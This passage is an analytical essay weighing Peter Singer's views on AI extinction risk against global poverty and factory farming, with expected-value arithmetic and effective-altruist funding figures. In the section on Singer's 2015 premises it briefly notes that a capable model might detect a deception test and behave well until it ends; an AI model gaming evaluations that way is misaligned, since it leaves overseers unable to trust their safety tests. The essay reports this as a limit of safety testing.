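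Singer's two positions are compatible, because a small group can give too much of its effort to a danger that governments almost ignore. Cowen had been asking him what effective altruists should do differently, so Singer's "too much" most naturally refers to that movement, whereas the statement is about the whole world's priorities.

However, effective altruists look for neglected problems because one more person can make a larger difference there. Singer told Wiblin and colleagues that neglect was one of his reasons for taking up the cause of animals in the 1970s. If the world was doing too little about AI, that was a reason for the movement to do more than its share. To keep both positions, Singer needs a further premise, for instance that governments can do things about AI that a small movement can't.

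There is some support for that premise. Gowers describes the work of Jacob Tsimerman, who announced a move into AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2026. Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term. Only governments can sign a treaty, although campaigners may have to persuade them to.

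The signature also suggests that Singer had begun to take the danger more seriously. In 2018 he had said that AI risk was nowhere near as immediate as climate change, and in 2019 he had left it off his list of risks that deserved a lot of money. The statement places it beside two risks from that list. Signing it also suggests that he thought the danger could be reduced, since a call for a global effort would otherwise make little sense.

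### Singer's premises in 2026

The forecast of 50 years now looks too long. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that is very pessimistic about advanced AI, write in *The Problem* (2024) that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Tsimerman changed careers partly because of safety and partly because he no longer saw much future for the kind of mathematical research he enjoyed.

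Singer has heard similar forecasts from people he knows well, including the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading figure in effective altruism. In extracts Singer published from a conversation on *Lives Well Lived*, the podcast he hosts with de Lazari-Radek, MacAskill said he had grown increasingly concerned about AI and thought enormous changes within five or ten years more likely than not. He worries about humanity losing control to AI systems, but even more about AI concentrating power in a few hands. In these extracts Singer asks how to balance present problems against future ones but does not give his own view of the risk.

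Even if general AI does not arrive until 2050, Singer's plan could leave little time to act. Waiting twenty or thirty years from 2019 would take people to 2039 or 2049, leaving them between one and eleven years to use what they had learned.

In 2015, Singer could not see what anyone might do about AI risk. He was right that people would learn more about alignment as the technology took shape, but it took less than 20 years. Developers can now test a model for deceptive behaviour before they release it, and hold it back if it does badly. This makes the risk tractable only to a limited extent, because a more capable model might detect the test and behave well until it ends, and a developer that sets its own standards can also relax them.

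Singer's belief that the chances are small has also become harder to defend, although nobody can measure them as astronomers measure the chances of asteroid impacts. *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) reports an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years. One researcher's judgement is weak evidence, but the figure is more than ten times the level at which Singer said action would be worthwhile. Gowers notes that some circles don't consider a 30 per cent chance within five years an extreme view, though he is very uncertain himself. People can support safety research without accepting such high figures. The psychologist Steven Pinker distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

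### Counting only people now alive

If the probability is anywhere near 10 per cent, the case for reducing it no longer depends on future generations. Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This is right if he means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent, which gives a one in a thousand chance of saving roughly 8.2 billion people. If he means cutting a 10 per cent risk by a thousandth of itself, the expected number saved is only about 820,000.

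The calculation counts only the lives of people who already exist, so someone who holds the prior existence view can accept it. By the same method, eliminating the asteroid risk would save only about a thousandth as many lives.

The calculation assumes that the work succeeds, which Singer doubted. But the higher the initial risk, the less successful the work has to be. The table shows how much of the total risk it would have to remove to save those eight million expected lives.

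| Total risk of extinction from AI | Share of the risk the work must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | All of it |
| 1 per cent | One tenth |
| 10 per cent | One hundredth |
| 30 per cent | One three-hundredth |

At Singer's threshold of 1 per cent, removing a tenth of the risk would be a considerable achievement for any group of researchers. At 10 per cent, they could achieve the same reduction by removing only a hundredth of the risk, which seems more feasible. This comparison slightly overstates how much easier the task is at high estimates, because people often give those estimates because they think alignment is very hard. MIRI's researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. If they are right about how hard the problem is, even a hundredth of the risk might be difficult to remove.

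The calculation also depends on timing. If a takeover were 50 to 100 years away, as Singer guessed in 2018, many people now alive would die of other causes first. Most of the victims would be people not yet born, and the argument would again depend on how much their lives count. If a takeover is likely to come sooner, waiting is riskier and more people now alive are in danger.

Gowers has since joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Tsimerman announced in September 2026. His reasons resemble Wiblin's argument for insurance. He is not an expert and was less worried than Tsimerman, but he was unsure how worried he should be. With so much at stake, he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the risk.

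## AI risk against global poverty and animal suffering

Someone who believes that AI might kill everyone, and that research would make this a little less likely, could still do more good by buying mosquito nets, depending on how much the same money would achieve for each cause. Singer has several separate reasons for wanting effective altruists to give more of their attention to global poverty and animal suffering.

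### Confidence

Singer told the *New York Times* in 2024 that a person should put out the fire in the yard before going back to the fire retardant. His reason was confidence that this would do good. In a 2023 interview for Conversations with Tyler, he had listed "uncertainty about whether we can actually make a positive difference" among his concerns about very long-term thinking.

An expected-value calculation gives no extra weight to certainty, so uncertainty favours bed nets only if it lowers the expected benefit of AI safety work below theirs. The cost of saving a life gives a rough idea of how far that benefit would have to fall. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, estimates that its past donations to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell have saved over 100,000 lives. It gave a little over $1 billion, or about $10,000 per life saved, which is four times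 the figure Singer used in 2015.

Another $1 billion spent on AI safety would match that record if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 82,000, counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive. That is about one eight-thousandth of the risk from AI if the risk is 10 per cent, and about one eight-hundredth if it is 1 per cent, Singer's threshold. Both reductions seem modest for $1 billion, so uncertainty about whether the work will succeed is a weak reason to prefer the nets.

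The chance that AI safety work will do harm is a better reason to fund bed nets instead than the chance that it will achieve nothing. Suppose a safety programme has a 50 per cent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. It saves an expected 410,000 lives, about four times as many as the same money would save by buying bed nets through GiveWell. If it also has a 45 per cent chance of raising the risk by one in 10,000, the expected saving falls to 41,000 lives, fewer than the nets would save. Jacob Davis's Jacobin article *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Davis argues that several kinds of safety research have made AI systems perform better without solving alignment, and he notes that many effective altruists make the same criticism.

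The example of the fire also assumes that the retardant can wait until tomorrow. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking writes that AI powerful enough to transform the world may arrive within the next few years. Safety organisations need time to hire and expand, so money is worth more to them now than in two years. If that forecast is right, AI risk, like the fire, needs attention now.

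### The hinge of history

In his October 2021 column *The Hinge of History*, Singer gave a different reason for favouring present causes, that they may also protect the future. He started from a claim by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, that we could be living at the start of the "tiny sliver of time" in which the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated. Karnofsky thought our descendants, who might be digital minds, could begin to spread beyond Earth this century and found a civilisation that lasts for tens of billions of years. Parfit had written in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", though he thought the dangerous period might last a few centuries.

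Singer considers the objection that if we don't populate the galaxy, someone else will. Karnofsky, drawing on a 2018 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, answers that nobody has heard from aliens because intelligent life is extremely rare, and we may be the only example in our galaxy. Singer grants that this could be true and asks what we should do about it.

Singer first gives a warning, which he takes partly from Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism. Next to billions of years of future life, every present problem short of extinction can shrink to almost nothing, and almost any act that improves our odds of survival can seem justified. Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes, and the Nazis used the promise of a thousand-year Reich. Singer doesn't suggest that any current longtermist would tolerate atrocities, but he points out that Marx never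 imagined a regime would terrorise people in his name. He concludes that people should reduce extinction risk in ways that also help those alive now and in the near future. If this is the hinge of history, he thinks that reducing poverty and expanding education are about as likely to help as almost anything else we could do, and if it isn't, they will still have done good.

This is attractive because a donor who accepts it does not need to know whether we are at the hinge. But the person who reposted Singer's column on a forum for effective altruists thought it extremely unlikely that fighting poverty reduces existential risk as well as targeted work such as AI safety research, and said that Singer owed readers an explanation. Another reader cited a mathematical model in which inequality contributes to the collapse of societies. The model slightly supports Singer's view, but such a collapse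 would fall far short of extinction, and the model does not address AI.

Singer's argument succeeds only if poverty relief and targeted work reduce extinction risk by almost exactly the same amount. Given through GiveWell, $1 billion might save 100,000 lives. On Bostrom's lowest count of future lives, that is equivalent to reducing extinction risk by one in 100 billion. Targeted work costing the same sum would be the better choice if its reduction exceeded that of poverty relief by more than this. It would be a remarkable coincidence if such different activities came so close. For someone who counts only people now alive, the threshold is one in 82,000, and the side benefits of fighting poverty could well decide the matter.

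In reply to the warning about Marx and the Nazis, one reader imagined telling the young Singer to keep quiet about factory farming, because people who learned how many billions of animals were suffering might use that to justify genocide. He would rightly have ignored the advice. This reader argued that people can misuse any morality that ranks problems by importance, so the warning counts against Singer's own causes too. A second reader answered that a morality with absolute prohibitions can rank problems and still rule out atrocities on principle. Singer can't use this defense, since he would torture a terrorist's child to find a nuclear bomb.

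Singer's examples bear on whether spreading a view is dangerous, not on whether the view is false. They give people who work on preventing extinction a good reason to renounce violence and to distrust anyone who claims that the stakes excuse it. They don't show that a grant for AI safety research would do more good if it went to a school.

### The public face of the movement

Singer's most persistent worry is about recruitment. He told Wiblin and colleagues in 2019 that effective altruists had been wrong to concentrate on a few wealthy and sophisticated donors, because most charitable money comes from people who give smaller amounts. He thought global poverty would attract far more of these people than extinction would. He respected work on existential risk and wanted it to continue, but worried that it was close to becoming the movement's public face.

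Singer argued that longtermists, too, would benefit from a broad movement. When he first began campaigning for animals, most campaigners cared about cats and dogs. He criticised them for this, but some later learned that far more farm animals suffer and joined the campaigns he thought more important. Similarly, people might join effective altruism to help the poor, then hear the arguments about the long-term future and do the research that longtermists need. The comparison is an odd choice for Singer because it treats global poverty, like cats and dogs, as the less important cause that draws people in.

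Wiblin replied that people who work on extinction need a narrower movement. He said that almost anyone can usefully give to a poverty charity, whereas reducing existential risk depends on people with influence over policy and on donors willing to do a lot of research. He suggested that the two groups might use different names, and that those focused on the distant future could call themselves longtermists. Singer agreed that this was possible and might help the other groups make their views clear.

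More people worry about extinction than Singer expected. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But effective altruism's association with that fear has made it political enemies. In September 2026 the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of sanctimony. Singer was right that making extinction risk the public face of the movement would cause trouble, though the trouble came from government hostility rather than public indifference.

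The argument about recruitment depends on which causes newcomers see, and these can differ from the causes that get the most money. Effective altruists could advertise mosquito nets and spend most of their funds on AI. Singer couldn't object to that on principle, since he and de Lazari-Radek have argued that some acts are right only if they stay secret. In practice, though, journalists add up the grants, and donors who joined to fight malaria might feel cheated.

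Asked in the online question session of July 2024 what effective altruism was getting most wrong, Singer said it placed too much emphasis on longtermism. He said he wasn't against longtermism, but the impression that the movement was mostly about it made it harder to teach a wide public that some ways of doing good are hundreds of times more effective than others. He gave similar advice about his own cause, warning animal advocates not to get too far ahead of the public by talking about insects.

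In the same session, Singer admitted that he had no principled limit on expected-value reasoning and referred the reader back to his answer about longtermism. His judgement about what attracts people therefore acts as a limit in his ethics. It is poorly suited to that role because it could change with public opinion even if the expected values stayed the same.

Singer's worry about callousness is more serious than the one about recruitment. He told Cowen in 2023 that people who learn to ignore present suffering may become more callous, which could make the world worse in the long run. Longtermists have as much reason as anyone to care about that. But Singer gave no evidence that this happens, and a person can prioritize preventing extinction without ignoring the poor.

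### The meat-eater problem

Singer is most confident about the immediate effects of helping the poor. The later effects are harder to judge. He is particularly troubled that people eat more meat as they become richer, because most of the extra meat comes from factory farms. Saving a life or raising an income may therefore cause animals to suffer. Philosophers call this the meat-eater problem.

For a long time Singer thought factory farming was a stage that countries would go through as they grew richer, and that their people would later become more humane and abolish it. He told Cowen that he had been prepared to accept the harm to animals in the meantime for that outcome. By 2023 he had "become less confident", because there had been so little progress in the 48 years since *Animal Liberation*. When Cowen asked him to imagine that nothing improved for another 70 or 80 years, Singer said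 there would then be a real question whether it would have been better if people had never become prosperous.

Whether the good of saving a person's life outweighs the suffering of the chickens that person eats depends heavily on how much weight a chicken's suffering is given, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a person saved by a bed net eats five factory-farmed chickens a year, each of which lives for six weeks in misery, for a total of 30 weeks. In the 2024 session a reader mentioned estimates by the research group Rethink Priorities that chickens have about a third of a human's capacity to suffer. At that weight, the chickens' misery would equal ten weeks of human misery, which a good year of human life easily outweighs. If the person grew rich enough to eat 30 chickens a year, the total would be 60 weeks, which is more than a year. At a weight of one three-hundredth,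 the same 30 chickens would count for about four days.

Singer told the reader that the Rethink Priorities estimates might be roughly correct or wrong by orders of magnitude. He didn't think letting people die of preventable diseases would lead to a kinder world, and he expected a world without poverty to be more likely to care about animals. He admitted that this answer was inadequate. It also relies on a forecast about distant effects, and he distrusts such forecasts when people use them to justify work on extinction.

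The problem affects the case for bed nets less than the case against extinction, which assumes that the future will contain more good than bad. Singer called this "a reasonable assumption" in 2019. Merten quotes Singer's 2015 book as saying that Americans raise and slaughter 9.1 billion animals a year, which is nearly 30 per person, or almost 3,000 over a life of a hundred years. If humanity continued like this for a billion years and the higher estimates of animal suffering were right, the enormous number in Bostrom's calculation could represent a gain from extinction.

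Singer does not draw that conclusion, and it would be premature. People might give up factory farming because they come to care about animals, or because a cheaper product replaces meat. He told Cowen that reason can lead people to a wider ethic, though nobody yet knows how far that ethic will spread. Human extinction would end factory farming, but it would remove any chance of a better future, and wild animals would go on suffering.

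Still, Singer's statements about a "vast loss" are more confident than they should be. Cowen asked him whether he wished humans had never settled the New World, given how many more intelligent mammals might be alive there. Singer said he did not, but agreed that the question was intractable, partly because nobody knows how to compare the well-being of bison with that of people. His claim that extinction would be a loss for all sentient beings requires the same sort of comparison over a far longer period.

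If the value of the future depends so heavily on how people treat animals, campaigning against factory farms is also a way to improve the long term. It would prevent suffering now and make human survival worth more. The overlap Singer claimed for poverty relief in 2021 is easier to defend for this cause. In 2024 he said that if he were in his twenties he might become a full-time campaigner, either for effective altruism in general or against factory farming.

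### Where the money has gone

In the July 2024 session, Singer said his impression was that the movement had learned its lesson and that longtermism was less prominent than a couple of years before, though he added that he could be wrong. But spending on AI was about to rise steeply, according to Coefficient Giving's published figures for its own commitments.

| Field | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
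| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by late summer |

Meanwhile, funding for global health was shrinking. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) attributed the fall in the movement's total grants since 2022 entirely to reductions in global health, though another hoped the apparent drop in GiveWell's grants was only a matter of timing. By Jacobin's count, Coefficient Giving gave about $840 million in 2025, including nearly $490 million for long-term and existential risks and only about $150 million for global health and development.

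That count is incomplete. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, puts its 2025 total at over $1 billion, and a commenter on *Eric Dalva's quick takes* points out that the organisation now lists only selected grants. But even if the missing $160 million or so had all gone to global health, long-term causes would still have received considerably more.

In 2026 funding for poverty caught up. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, and in July called this a one-off surge. But on 30 November it committed another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, bringing the total to $4.5 billion over three years (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). GiveWell forecasts in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that its grants from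 all donors will approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025. As of August, the largest grant Coefficient Giving had announced was $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of which GiveWell paid $64 million. Its largest grant for AI safety is $160 million.

So at the biggest funder, spending on AI has not displaced spending on the poor. One participant in the discussion under Dalva's quick takes called the extra money for GiveWell a bad decision. Singer may also have been right about longtermism in a narrower sense, because Coefficient Giving explains its spending on AI by what may happen within a few years, and someone who cares only about people now alive could accept that reasoning.

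There is less evidence about careers, but it suggests that people are moving towards AI work. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, interviewed Singer on its podcast in 2019, and the interview's page now advertises a crash course on transformative AI. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* mentions others who want the movement to return to global health and animal welfare. It recommends instead that effective altruists work on neglected questions about AI, such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power. If the people most worried about AI stop using the movement's name, the movement may get the public face Singer wanted, but it would be smaller.

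### Ties to the AI companies

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies that build the most powerful AI, where many effective altruists work. His complaint differs from Singer's because he wants humanists to take the lead in opposing AI and doesn't want people to worry less about it. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicted that its IPO would bring the movement billions of dollars.

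According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. Jacobin puts the company's value at around $1.5 trillion. At that price, the 5 per cent would be worth $75 billion, more than sixteen times what Coefficient Giving has promised GiveWell's programmes over three years. However, not all of it has to go to causes that effective altruists favour.

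Jacobin also uses the valuation to argue that AI safety is no longer neglected, but this confuses investment in Anthropic with spending on safety. Investors buy the company's shares because they expect profits, and most of what it spends to earn those profits doesn't go to safety. The conflict of interest is more serious. Singer warned in 2016 that AI researchers have a motive to make their field sound momentous. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares have a motive to prefer research that leaves the companies free to grow over campaigns to stop them. However, Coefficient Giving encourages staff at these companies to leave and start their own safety projects, which suggests that the ties don't completely prevent independence.

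Money for the poor has begun to depend on the same companies. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that the charity will receive part of the proceeds if those investments pay off. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that major donors to AI safety, including Dustin Moskovitz, have much of their wealth invested in AI. Moskovitz's foundation provides most of Coefficient Giving's money and pays for much of GiveWell's expansion, so a crash in AI shares could leave less money for mosquito nets as well as for safety research.
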